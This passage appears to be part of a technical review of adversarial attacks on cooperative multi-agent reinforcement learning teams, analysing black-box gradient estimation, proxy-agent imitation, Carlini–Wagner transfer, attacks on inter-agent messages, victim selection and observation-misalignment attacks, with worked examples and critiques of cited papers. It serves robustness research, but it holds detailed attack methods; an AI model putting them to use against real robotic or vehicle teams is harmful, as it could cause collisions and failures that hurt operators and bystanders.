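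Several of their agents take images of 84 × 84 pixels as input, so a full gradient estimate requires 14,112 queries. To use fewer queries, their second version measures the slope at a random sample of pixels, keeps the pixels where it is steep, measures the neighbours of those pixels, and repeats. The table gives the results for an agent in a driving simulator when the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.05.

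| Attack | Queries per image | Reward over 500 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571.4 |
| One-step gradient attack with the weights | – | 5.8 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 |
| Sampled, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 |
| Sampled, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 |
| Sampled, 40 rounds | about 3,510 | 43.2 |
| Substitute policy | none | 45.2 |

Estimating the gradient with full finite differences did almost as much damage as computing it from the weights. The sampled version used a quarter of the queries and did about as well as an attack through a substitute policy, which sent the victim no queries but assumes that the attacker has the same environment and knows the training algorithm. When the permitted change was doubled, ten rounds of sampling were enough to cut the reward to 22.3, so a larger change makes up for a rougher gradient.

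Pan and colleagues also bound the error. If the search finds all S features whose slope is at least θ, out of d features in total, then the absolute errors of the estimated slopes add up to at most

S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ

where C is a constant. The first term is the error of the finite differences themselves and shrinks quickly with the step h. The second is the price of treating the remaining slopes as zero. The search finds the steep features efficiently only if they lie next to one another, which is plausible for images, where neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. In a StarCraft observation, an enemy's health may stand next to its position in the list, and there is no obvious reason why a steep slope in one should predict a steep slope in the other. The savings may therefore be smaller for the teams in most multi-agent benchmarks.

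Reusing a perturbation also saves queries. Pan and colleagues computed one perturbation from the gradient averaged over the first ten frames and added it to every later frame. The reward fell to 9.4, as low as when they computed a new perturbation for each frame. Random noise applied in the same way had no effect. They also printed a perturbation as a patch and mounted it in front of a small physical robot. The robot took the targeted action at 50 per cent of viewing angles, compared with 55 per cent for a patch made with the weights.

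Reuse does not always work, though. On a simulated running robot, the version that combined sampling with reuse had no effect at the smaller of two budgets. A reused perturbation also might not stay effective for long in a battle, because a unit's observation changes abruptly when enemies die or move out of sight, whereas the view from a car changes gradually.

### Training a substitute team

An attacker can train the substitute in two ways. An attacker with access to the environment can train a new team on the same task from scratch. That team may perform as well as the target but play differently, for instance by attacking the enemies in another order. An attacker with recordings of the target's observations and actions can instead train a model to imitate the target team.

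AdapAM, the black-box attack of Chen and colleagues, imitates. Its substitutes, which they call proxy agents, come from multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains two networks for each agent in the target team:

1. The attacker collects pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) of what agent i observed and what it did.
2. A generator receives an observation and produces an action.
3. A discriminator receives an observation–action pair and gives it a score. Training teaches it to tell the real agent's pairs from the generator's.
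4. The generator learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the real agent's.

The two networks train against each other, and the generator should end up close to the real policy, so that π_proxy(a | o) ≈ πᵢ(a | o) for each agent i. The generator then serves as the proxy, and the attack no longer needs the discriminator. Each agent requires its own pair of networks, so a team of 27 Marines requires 54.

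In adversarial imitation, the generators usually act in the environment, so the discriminators also score the situations that the generators' actions lead to. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their generators did this, or how many pairs they collected. Both would affect how good the proxies are and how much access the attack requires.

### The Carlini–Wagner search

The attacker knows the proxies' weights and can apply any white-box method to them. AdapAM uses the one that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed for image classifiers. Given the true observation o and a target action ã, it looks for the perturbed observation õ that minimises

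‖o − õ‖₂ + f(õ), with f(õ) = max( max over a ≠ ã of Z(a | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 )

Z(a | õ) is the logit of action a, the raw score that the network computes before applying the softmax function. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities p(a) = exp Z(a) / Σ exp Z(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. The action with the highest logit is also the most probable.

The first term is the size of the change, measured as straight-line distance. The second is the margin by which the highest logit among the other actions exceeds the target action's logit. If "lift" has the highest logit, at 1.40, and the target action "wait" has 1.14, the margin term is 0.26. The term's minimum is zero, which it reaches when the two logits are equal, so raising the logit of "wait" further does not reduce the formula's value. Carlini and Wagner's own version sets the minimum to an adjustable number, −κ, instead of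 zero. With κ above zero, the search continues until the target action's logit leads by κ.

The sum also depends on the scale of the logits. If moving the observation by 0.1 lowers the margin by less than 0.1, the move increases the sum, so the formula is at its minimum with no perturbation. Multiplying all the logits by ten would leave the proxy's choices unchanged but could make the same perturbation lower the sum. Carlini and Wagner describe an older attack with the same two parts that avoids this problem by weighting the distance with a constant and searching for the constant's best value. The formula in the AdapAM paper has no such constant, although an implementation could easily include one.

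### When the substitute is fooled and the victim is not

Suppose, as before, that the real robot's logit for "lift" is 3 × grip − 2 × distance and its logit for "wait" is always 0.95. The attacker wants the robot to wait. The attacker's substitute has learned the "lift" logit exactly but gives "wait" a logit of 1.14.

| Distance, grip | "Lift", both | "Wait", substitute | Substitute's action | "Wait", real robot | Real robot's action |
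|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60 (true) | 1.40 | 1.14 | lift | 0.95 | lift |
| 0.242, 0.537 | 1.13 | 1.14 | wait | 0.95 | lift |
| 0.28, 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.14 | wait | 0.95 | wait |

The Carlini–Wagner search stops at about the second row, where the substitute has only just switched to "wait". The real robot still scores "lift" 0.18 above "wait", so the perturbation doesn't transfer and the robot lifts the crate as usual.

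Setting κ to 0.26 moves the search to the third row, where the real robot also waits, but doubles the size of the change. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.10 would also have succeeded with this substitute. It uses the whole budget even if the substitute has already switched, and ends at a distance of 0.30 and a grip of 0.50, where the "lift" logit is 0.90.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 of them and found that Carlini–Wagner perturbations transferred much worse than those of an iterative gradient-sign attack, and that targeted attacks transferred significantly less often than untargeted ones. *TREND* (2020) attributes the poor transfer at κ = 0 to perturbations that produce low-confidence errors and are tailored to one network. In that study, too, a higher κ improved transfer but made the perturbations larger.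 AdapAM's attack is targeted and uses κ = 0, and both choices led to worse transfer between image classifiers. Observations with a hundred features may behave differently from images with thousands of pixels, but that would need testing.

Chen and colleagues chose the Carlini–Wagner method because, they say, it can mislead the target agent with a 100 per cent success rate. Carlini and Wagner reported that rate for image classifiers whose architecture and parameters they knew completely, and without a fixed budget. In AdapAM, the model with known parameters is the proxy, so the figure does not measure how often the real agent is misled. Carlini and Wagner tested transfer separately, using high-confidence perturbations.

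### What transfer depends on

In the example, the two networks disagree only when the "lift" logit lies between 0.95 and 1.14. If the recordings include no cases in that range, the substitute could match every recorded action and still have its boundary in the wrong place. The recordings contain no logits, so an attacker can see which action was chosen but not by how much. A competent team makes this worse, because it keeps to a narrow range of situations and rarely comes near the decisions an attacker wants to change.

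The attack creates situations that are missing from the recordings. If one robot waits at the wrong moment, the crate tilts and the partner strains, and a substitute trained on normal play has no examples of how the real team reacts. The perturbed observation may also be inconsistent, for example if it shows a firm grip from a partner who is far away. The attacker could record more data during the attack and retrain, but AdapAM trains its proxies in advance.

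Memory is another source of mismatch. The QMIX agents that Chen and colleagues attacked would normally have recurrent networks, but the paper defines a proxy as a mapping from only the current observation to an action. Such a proxy can at best learn the victim's most common response to each observation. A proxy with memory must receive the same falsified readings as the victim, or the two will gradually diverge. This is easy to get wrong when the attack switches victims.

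AdapAM gives each agent its own proxy, which makes sense when a team has different kinds of units. But if the whole team shares one set of weights, the attacker could pool the recordings and train a single proxy on all of them. For the 27 Marines, that proxy would have up to 27 times as much data as a proxy for a single Marine.

Evidence from single robots suggests that transfer varies a good deal with the type of policy. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) computed perturbations on one robot policy trained from demonstrations and applied them to policies trained with other algorithms on the same task. These perturbations usually did more harm than random noise, but generally less than perturbations transferred between policies trained with the same algorithm. Two of the more recent policy types were less vulnerable than the rest to perturbations from other algorithms.

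There are few direct measurements of transfer for teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attacks agents in environments with several parties, cites earlier work as showing strong transfer in reinforcement learning, even from recurrent to non-recurrent networks. It leaves the transfer of its own attack to future work.

### The missing transfer rate

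Neither the AdapAM preprint nor the version Chen and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026 reports how often the proxies chose the same action as the real agents, or how often a perturbation that fooled a proxy also fooled its target. The experimenters could easily have collected both figures, since they ran the real team in a simulator and could log every action.

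The damage to the team is only indirect evidence. AdapAM lowered the reward in all eight environments, so its perturbations clearly affected the victims, but a victim can also do harm by taking a wrong action other than the intended one. In several environments, larger random noise added to every agent's observation did nearly as much damage without any target action. It would be more informative to run the same search once on the proxies and once on the real weights. The difference in damage would show how much not knowing the weights weakens the attack.

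AdapAM might do well even with mediocre proxies because its selection policy trains against the real team. If a certain target action rarely transfers, the policy can learn to choose others. This is a sensible design, but part of the attack's success may come from trial and error on the real team rather than from accurate imitation.

An attacker who can query the victim, even if it returns only actions, has a simpler remedy. In the example, the attacker could have submitted the reading from the second row, seen the victim return "lift", and tried again with a larger change. A few such checks take far fewer queries than estimating a gradient.

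### Agents that exchange learned messages

Perturbing observations has at least one advantage for transfer, because each feature has the same meaning in every network's input. For example, "Grip 0.54" denotes a grip of 0.54 whether the substitute or the victim receives it. This shared meaning is lost when agents exchange messages in a code that their own networks have learned.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that pool what they see to detect objects. Each agent's network turns its camera or laser-scanner data into a feature map, a grid of numbers from an intermediate layer, and sends it to the others. The receiver combines all the feature maps and draws boxes around the objects. One malicious agent changes each number in its message by at most 0.1. The researchers ruled out query-based attacks because even the best methods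 needed thousands of queries on small images, too many for an attack in real time.

They therefore trained a substitute with the same architecture and training data as the victim, which is about as favourable to the attacker as a black-box test can be. The table shows the detection score (average precision, higher is better) with two agents, one of them the attacker.

| Attack | Objects on a table | Self-driving vehicles |
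|---|---|---|
| None | 66.28 | 82.19 |
| Ordinary transfer | 66.21 | 81.31 |
| Transfer after aligning the messages | 42.59 | 72.45 |
| White-box | below 1 | 7.55 |

Ordinary transfer had almost no effect. Training doesn't force two networks to represent information in the same way, so a different random initialization is enough to produce different internal representations. Tu and colleagues give the example of two networks whose feature maps hold the same information but with the channels in a different order, so that a perturbation designed for one is close to noise in the other.

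They intercepted real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones. A discriminator learns to tell real messages from the substitute's, while the substitute learns both to fool it and to detect objects. The attacker doesn't need to know which scene each message came from. This discriminator serves the same purpose as AdapAM's, but it compares only messages rather than observation–action pairs. The alignment helped considerably, although most of the gap to the white-box attack remained, especially for vehicles. The method also requires the attacker to read the team's communications.

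The detection score also depends on the size of the team. Under the white-box attack on vehicles, it rose from 7.55 with two agents to 52.31 with four and 76.18 with six, because each additional honest message dilutes the false one. With three attackers among six agents, the score fell to 51.58 when the attackers optimised their perturbations separately and to 35.13 when they optimised them together.

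Some newer work on communication still uses access to the weights. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) uses white-box knowledge of the target system to find the messages, the agent and the moments that make an attack on communication most effective.

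## Choosing which agent to attack, and towards which action

A perturbation does little harm if the agent it fools has nothing important to do at that moment. An attacker that perturbs one agent at a time must therefore choose which agent to perturb and which action to push it towards. Adaptive selection means making both choices again at every time step, based on the current state of the environment. In AdapAM, the black-box attack of Chen and colleagues, a learned policy makes these choices, and the proxy agents then provide the gradients for the perturbation.

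### Why the best victim changes

Suppose three footballers are trying to score. A passes to B, B passes to C, and C shoots. The table gives invented probabilities that the move fails if a given player takes the wrong action at a given moment.

| Moment | A errs | B errs | C errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the ball | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B has the ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C has the ball | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

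Suppose also that the team always scores if nobody errs, that every perturbation causes an error, and that the errors do their damage independently. An attacker that follows the ball perturbs A, then B, then C. The move survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, so the attack prevents the goal 90 per cent of the time. Other ways of choosing the victim give different results:

| Players perturbed | Goals prevented |
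|---|---|
| A random player at each moment | 49% |
| A throughout | 50% |
| C throughout | 64% |
| The most important player at each moment | 90% |
| All three throughout | 92% |

If the attacker must target the same player throughout, C is the best choice, because a bad shot hurts the team most. But C's errors do no harm while A has the ball, so an attacker that ranks the players once and always targets the top one wastes its perturbations during that time. Targeting whichever player has the ball does almost as much damage as perturbing everyone and alters a third as many observations. It would have no advantage over a fixed target if one player kept the ball throughout.

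Many attacks use a fixed victim without ranking the agents. Li and colleagues, for example, made the first agent in the team their attacker. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead searches for the group of agents whose corruption does the most damage. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A team of 100 agents contains about 17 trillion groups of ten. A greedy search, which adds the most damaging remaining agent at each step, needs only 955 evaluations, but it can miss two agents that can replace each other, because losing just one of them does no damage. The paper's method combines greedy search with reinforcement learning. Choosing a group in advance suits an intruder who must decide which machines to break into before the task begins.

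Testing a team by disturbing every agent doesn't show how it copes when only one is disturbed. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that policies that withstand noise in all agents' actions may fail when a single agent receives noisy observations.

### AdapAM's selection policy

AdapAM divides the decision between two classifiers. The agent classifier C₁ takes the global state s and gives each agent a probability. After drawing an agent i, the attack encodes it as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen agent and a 0 for every other. The action classifier C₂ takes the state together with this vector and gives a probability to each action ã that the attacker might want agent i to take. The probability of a particular pair is the product of the two:

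π(i, ã | s) = C₁(i | s) · C₂(ã | s, i)

If the agent classifier gives Marine 3 a probability of 0.6, and the action classifier then gives "move north" a probability of 0.5, the attack pushes Marine 3 north with a probability of 0.3.

On the StarCraft map 8m, eight Marines fight eight enemy Marines. Each agent has 14 actions: an attack on each of the eight enemies, movement in four directions, stop, and a "no-op" for dead units. A single classifier over all combinations of agent and action would need 8 × 14 = 112 outputs, while the two classifiers need 8 + 14 = 22. On 27m_vs_30m, where each of the 27 Marines has 36 actions, the number of outputs falls from 972 to 63.

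Chen and colleagues say this design reduces the search space and that learning both choices at once would make convergence difficult. But all 112 pairs are still available, and the attacker has to find out by trial which of them hurt the team. The split probably helps because one network chooses the actions for every agent, so what it learns about luring one Marine out of position can carry over to the others. Some pairs are useless, such as ordering a dead Marine to move or a living one to shoot an enemy out of range. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the attack filters these out or has to learn to avoid them.

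The policy trains by playing against the real team:

1. Draw an agent and a target action from the two classifiers.
2. Use that agent's proxy to compute a perturbation, and add it to the agent's observation.
3. Let the whole team act.
4. Record the attacker's reward, rᵃ = −R(s, a, s′), which is the team's reward with its sign reversed.
5. Update the networks from batches of recorded steps.

The updates follow soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that seeks a high return while keeping the policy somewhat random, so that it continues to explore. A critic network Q estimates the attacker's future return from each choice. Training moves its estimate towards

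y = rᵃ + γ[ Q̄(s′, i′, ã′) − α log π(i′, ã′ | s′) ]

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, i′ and ã′ are the attacker's next choices, and α sets the value of randomness. Suppose the team earns 0.5 at this step, so rᵃ = −0.5. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1, a next estimate of −6 and a next choice that had probability 0.3, the target is −0.5 + 0.99 × (−6 + 0.12) ≈ −6.3. The classifiers then learn to favour pairs with high estimates, by minimising the average of α log π − Q. AdapAM trains two critics, each with its own slow copy, to make learning more stable.

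Because the training target includes the value of the attacker's next choice, the policy can plan ahead. It can pull a Marine out of position now, even if this does the team little immediate harm, to make a later attack more damaging. The records contain the attacker's intended action even when the victim takes a different one, so the policy can learn to avoid target actions that rarely transfer.

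### Results on ordinarily trained teams

Chen and colleagues attacked QMIX teams in eight environments and compared AdapAM with four other attacks. All of them acted at every time step. The first six rows show win rates and the last two show returns. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe | AMCA | AMI | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
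| SMAC 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| SMAC bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Particles, spread | −547 | −1,059 | −1,057 | −1,018 | −1,006 | −968 |
| Particles, reference | −9.7 | −38.8 | −37.7 | −36.6 | −36.8 | −35.1 |

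AdapAM did the most damage, or tied for the most, in six of the eight environments, and MASafe did the most in the two with the largest teams. The paper gives no margins of error, so the gap between 0 and 6 per cent on 8m might be noise if each figure comes from a few dozen games, though the gap between 0 and 32 per cent is harder to explain as noise.

The attackers differed greatly in what they could alter. "Lin", the two-step attack of 2020, perturbs one fixed agent, and AMI controls the actions of one agent. AMCA, from *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (2024), searches for the most critical agents and the worst actions for them, then perturbs those agents. MASafe perturbs every agent. On 27m_vs_30m, it altered 27 times as many observations per step as AdapAM but reduced the team's win rate by only five points more.

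It is unclear what the MASafe baseline was. Chen and colleagues describe it as random noise and credit it to *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022). But that paper perturbs observations with the fast gradient sign method rather than random noise, using access to the weights and a limit of 0.05 per feature. On a map with 11 Marines a side, this cut the win rate from 100 per cent to zero for QMIX and to 31 per cent for MAPPO. On 8m, Chen and colleagues measured a perturbation magnitude of 0.33 for MASafe, more than six times the original limit, and 0.12 for AdapAM. MASafe's results in the comparison are therefore weak evidence about the method Guo and colleagues published.

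### One agent at a time

AdapAM attacks one agent per time step, but it can choose any agent during a game, so the attacker needs write access to every agent's observations. On 27m_vs_30m, the attack alters one of the 27 agents' observations at each step but requires access to all 27.

An attacker with that much access could perturb the whole team. Adaptive selection limits how much the attacker alters, which may help it avoid notice, but it still has to break into just as many sensors or links. Chen and colleagues suggest sticking an adversarial patch on an agent's camera as a practical method. Because a patch stays in place, however, an attacker that switches victims at every step would need a patch on every camera and a way to turn each one on and off.

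Because agents have memory, a Marine that the attack perturbed three steps ago may still be acting on that false observation while the attack targets another. Several agents may therefore be behaving abnormally at once, even though only one is currently receiving a false observation.

Chen and colleagues tested only attackers that could reach the whole team, but the method could be adapted to an attacker who can reach only some of the agents. The agent classifier would need outputs only for the reachable agents, and the policy would have to be retrained. Testing the attack with one, three and five of the eight Marines reachable would show how quickly it weakens as access shrinks.

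### How much the selection contributes

Chen and colleagues claim as a contribution that their experiments show the effects of choosing the victim and the harmful action. The published paper doesn't support this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method and keeps the rest. Their evidence is that AdapAM outperforms attacks with fixed victims and nearly matches one that perturbs every agent. Those attacks also differ from AdapAM in how they compute perturbations, how large the perturbations are and what information about the team they use.

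To test how much the choice of agent matters, one could keep AdapAM's proxies and perturbation method but replace the agent classifier, first with a random draw and then with the best single agent for the whole game. The action classifier would have to be retrained each time, because its earlier training would have included few examples of some victims. A separate test could keep the agent classifier and pick the target action at random. On 8m, where the Marines are identical, attacking a random agent might work nearly as well as attacking a chosen one. The choice should matter more on 1c3s5z, where a team mixes three types of unit.

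### Evolutionary search over agents and actions

The closest thing to such a test comes from Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, RTCA, is a forerunner of AMCA. At each time step, it looks for the victims and actions that minimise an estimate of the team's future reward, Q̃(s, a), using an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with 400 random candidates, each a list of agents and of the actions they should take.
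2. Combine three candidates into a new one, D₁ + 0.5 × (D₂ − D₃), and mix it with an existing candidate.
3. Keep whichever of the two has the lower Q̃.
4. Repeat, then attack with the best candidate found.

Once the search has finished, RTCA perturbs the chosen agents with a one-step gradient attack that reads their weights.

For a single victim on 8m, the search is unnecessary, because evaluating all 112 pairs once would take less work than evaluating the first 400 candidates and would be certain to find the minimum. Two victims give 5,488 combinations and three give 153,664, so a search becomes worthwhile. Even then, the arithmetic in step 2 suits the problem poorly, because agent numbers are only labels. Combining agents 2, 7 and 3 gives 2 + 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 4, but Marine 4 may have nothing in common with the other three. The formula makes more sense for continuous actions such as steering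 angles, which the 2024 article on AMCA addresses.

Zhou and Liu could not take Q̃ from QMIX, because QMIX's team value assumes that every agent acts optimally. Instead, they let the fixed team play with some random actions and trained a separate network on the rewards that followed. The network therefore estimates how much reward the team will get if certain agents make a mistake now and the team then plays more or less normally. An attacker that intends to strike again at the next step needs to know the team's expected reward under continued attack, which AdapAM's critics are meant to estimate. RTCA lacks this estimate but can change the number of victims from one step to the next without retraining.

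The published descriptions of AMCA don't fit Chen and colleagues' criticism that it ignores the current state when it selects agents. RTCA feeds the current state into Q̃ at every step, and the abstract of the 2024 article defines critical agents as changing over time. The two attacks differ more clearly in how far ahead they look and in whether they need the weights.

In the other attacks that Zhou and Liu tested, the victims changed at random at every step. The table gives QMIX win rates with one victim and then with two. FGSM pushes a victim towards any wrong action, while PAAD has learned which actions hurt the team.

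| Map | No attack | FGSM, random victims | PAAD, random victims | RTCA, chosen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 90%, 42% | 77%, 52% | 84%, 29% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 65%, 13% | 87%, 10% | 52%, 10% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 65%, 13% | 65%, 10% | 32%, 0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 61%, 6% | 48%, 16% | 35%, 6% |

With one victim, selection helped on all three mixed maps, most clearly on the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots. It didn't reliably help among identical Marines, where PAAD did slightly better. Each figure comes from 32 games, so a single game shifts it by about three percentage points and small gaps mean little. With two victims on the mixed maps, attacking random agents already did so much damage that selection could add little. Selection seems to matter most when the attacker can reach few agents and the team's members do different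 jobs.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of victim selection, because PAAD learned its harmful actions with every agent under attack, and those actions may work poorly when only one is. It also doesn't include a fixed victim, and a unit that receives false observations for a whole battle might do more harm than one that receives them occasionally.

The figures also depend strongly on the settings. On 8m, the team still won 84 per cent of its games when RTCA attacked one agent, but won 17 per cent under AMCA in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The methods are not identical, and AMCA's perturbations in that comparison had a magnitude of 0.21, about twice RTCA's limit. Chen and colleagues also don't say how many agents AMCA perturbed at once. Random noise within RTCA's limit, applied to one or two agents, had almost no effect.

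RTCA's value estimate transfers fairly well between teams. Zhou and Liu trained Q̃ on games played by a team trained with a different algorithm, VDN, and used it to attack the QMIX team of three Stalkers and five Zealots. The QMIX team's win rate fell to 48 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when Q̃ was trained on its own games. An attacker could therefore learn which agents to attack without access to the target's weights, although RTCA still needs those weights to compute the perturbation.

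### Choosing messages, agents and moments by gradient

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, AAMAS 2026) applies target selection to teams whose agents communicate. Its white-box attacker alters some of the messages that one agent receives.

For each message from agent j to agent i, the attacker computes the gradient of a loss L with respect to the numbers in the message and adds up the absolute values:

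P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂mₖ|

A large P means a small change to the message would change the loss a lot. The attacker picks the messages with the highest P for each agent, then targets the agent whose selected messages have the highest total P. It attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold. AdapAM has no equivalent threshold, since its policy always selects a victim. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on as few as 15 per cent of time steps, but they don't explain how they chose the steps.

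The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones based on the agents' Q-values. In one of their tasks, up to 20 cars cross a network of four junctions, and each car can only stop or go. The table gives results for cars that share their observations, with attacks on about half of the time steps.

| How the attacker chose the car and the moment | Victim's actions changed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
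| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | 100% | 0.16 |
| Highest Q-value | 100% | 2.83 |
| Gap between highest and lowest Q-value | 96% | 15.23 |
| Gradient, aimed at the worst action | 99% | 18.03 |

Each car has only two actions, stop and go, so changing its action always means switching to the other one. All four attacks did this almost every time, yet the number of collisions ranged from hardly any to 18. This is better evidence that selection matters than the AdapAM comparison, because the success of the perturbations cannot explain the difference. It doesn't separate the effect of choosing the car from the effect of choosing the moment, since each rule chooses both.

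The choice of loss matters for the same reason. The researchers tried both the usual untargeted loss and a "maximum" loss, designed to raise the probability of the car's worst action. With two actions, both losses push the messages in the same direction, but their gradients differ in size. The untargeted gradient is proportional to the probability of the worse action, and the maximum-loss gradient is proportional to the probability of the better action. Suppose one car prefers to stop by a Q-value margin of 3, because another car is crossing in front of it, and a second car, on an empty road, prefers to go by 0.2. Other things equal, the untargeted gradient is larger for the second car, and the maximum-loss gradient is larger for the first.

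| Car | Probability of preferred action | Untargeted gradient | Maximum-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| On the empty road | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If messages affect both cars equally, the untargeted loss selects the car on the empty road, which is easy to fool, but fooling it does no harm. The maximum loss selects the car that is about to cause a crash. This probably explains why, in the same task, attacks on half of the time steps lowered the reward from −28.2 to only −31.7 with the untargeted loss, but to −218.4 with the maximum loss.

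The gradient rule was not always the best. At an attack rate of 75 per cent, for example, it caused 14 collisions, while the simple gap between Q-values caused 22. *Finding the Weakest Link* reports that its attacks did the most damage in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, with an average improvement of 42 per cent over the other attacks in those cases. The attacks did much less damage to agents that had learned to communicate with a vocabulary of four messages. The researchers also ran an ablation of the loss and of the choice of messages, but not of the choice of victim.

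Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task, attacking a quarter of the time steps with the gradient rule and the maximum loss raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98. According to the researchers, the team had settled on a good but not optimal policy, so some of the actions it rated poorly were improvements. Any rule that relies on the victims' own values inherits their mistakes. AdapAM avoids this problem by learning from the reward the team actually earns.

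A black-box attacker could compute gradients on proxy agents, but a proxy trained to imitate actions has no reliable Q-values. It can predict that a car will nearly always stop in a certain situation, but not whether stopping matters there. The attacker would need to observe the reward, as in AdapAM, or choose victims by a signal that doesn't require it. Andam and colleagues, for example, use how badly a model reconstructs each agent's observation.

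## Attacks that see only observations, or nothing

AdapAM needs the team's actions to train its proxies and the team's reward to learn which victims to choose, but an outsider may have access to neither. Andam and colleagues ask whether an attack can still work when the attacker has too little information to train a substitute for the victims' policies. Their paper, which first appeared in August 2025, presents two attacks. Misalign, called Align in an earlier version, is for an attacker who can read the agents' observations but not their actions or rewards. Hadamard is for an attacker who can read nothing. In both cases, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε.

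Both attacks assume that agents can cooperate because their views of the world are consistent. An attacker who makes those views inconsistent should therefore be able to break the cooperation without knowing what any agent would have done.

### Making observations disagree

To prepare Misalign, the attacker records what every agent observes at each time step and trains an alignment network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. Training needs no actions or rewards, because the recorded observations are both the inputs and the targets.

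During the attack, the attacker keeps f fixed and looks for perturbations that make its predictions as wrong as possible:

maximise Σᵢ ‖õᵢ − f(õ₋ᵢ)‖², with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every agent i

Here õᵢ = oᵢ + δᵢ is the perturbed observation of agent i, and õ₋ᵢ stands for the perturbed observations of all its teammates. The attacker knows the weights of f, so it can use projected gradient descent, this time on all the observations together.

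Suppose two agents both see a target at position 0.50, and f has learned that they always see it in the same place. The best prediction of one agent's reading is then the other agent's reading. With ε = 0.1, the attacker could do the following:

| Perturbation | First agent reads | Second agent reads | Squared error for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
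| +0.1 for both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Misalign selects the opposite shifts over the shared one. The shared shift changes each reading by at least as much, but the two agents still agree, so the prediction error stays at zero.

If f predicts both readings perfectly, the gradient of the squared error at the true observations is zero, and an attack that starts there, as the published algorithm does, never changes them. In practice f is always slightly wrong, and its errors determine the direction of the attack. If it predicts 0.51 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second, the gradient lowers the first agent's reading and raises the second's. A prediction of 0.49 for the first agent would reverse the shifts. The agents disagree in either case, so a rough predictor can be as useful for this purpose as an accurate one.

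That may help explain how little data the attack needs. Andam and colleagues normally train f on 5,000 time steps, but they also tried 1,000 to 100,000 and saw no gain from the larger sets. In the foraging game, 1,000 steps could be as few as 20 episodes, since the standard configuration in *lb foraging*, the game's public code, ends an episode after 50 steps.

The benchmarks may also make the recording phase unusually easy. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) points out that the original StarCraft maps have deterministic observations and starting positions that barely vary. A few battles therefore show an attacker much of what it will meet later. But three of the six StarCraft tasks in the study come from a newer version of the benchmark that randomises the units and their starting positions. The data-size results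 are averages over each benchmark's tasks, so they don't show whether 1,000 steps are also enough on those three.

The attack also takes little compute. A single gradient step often does about as much damage as ten, which helps if the attacker has to alter readings while the team is moving. Recurrent networks generally did best of the three types tried for f, and by a wide margin in the warehouse. A robot there sees only the cells around it, so what its teammates saw earlier is probably a useful clue to what it sees now.

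### Patterns that need no reading

Hadamard skips the recording and the network. It gives every agent a pattern of +ε and −ε, chosen so that the patterns of any two agents are orthogonal. This means that multiplying them feature by feature and adding up the products gives zero. With four features and ε = 0.1, two agents could receive:

- (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
- (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)

The products add up to 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Each product is either +0.01 or −0.01, so the sum can be zero only if the signs differ in exactly half of the features. If both agents' true observations are the same four values, the attack makes the observations they receive differ by 0.2 on two of those values, whatever the values are.

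Two agents could disagree more than this, because opposite patterns would differ in all four features. But three agents can't all have patterns opposite to one another. With three agents, the average pair can differ in at most two-thirds of the features, and with ten, at most 56 per cent. Orthogonal patterns, which differ in 50 per cent, come close to the limit for large teams.

Random signs also make two agents differ in half of the features on average, so the advantage of Hadamard is that it guarantees this difference for every pair. The guarantee matters with eight features, where about one random pair in seven differs in two features or fewer. It matters much less with 64 features, where two random patterns nearly always differ in between 24 and 40. Hadamard should therefore beat random signs mainly when observations are short.

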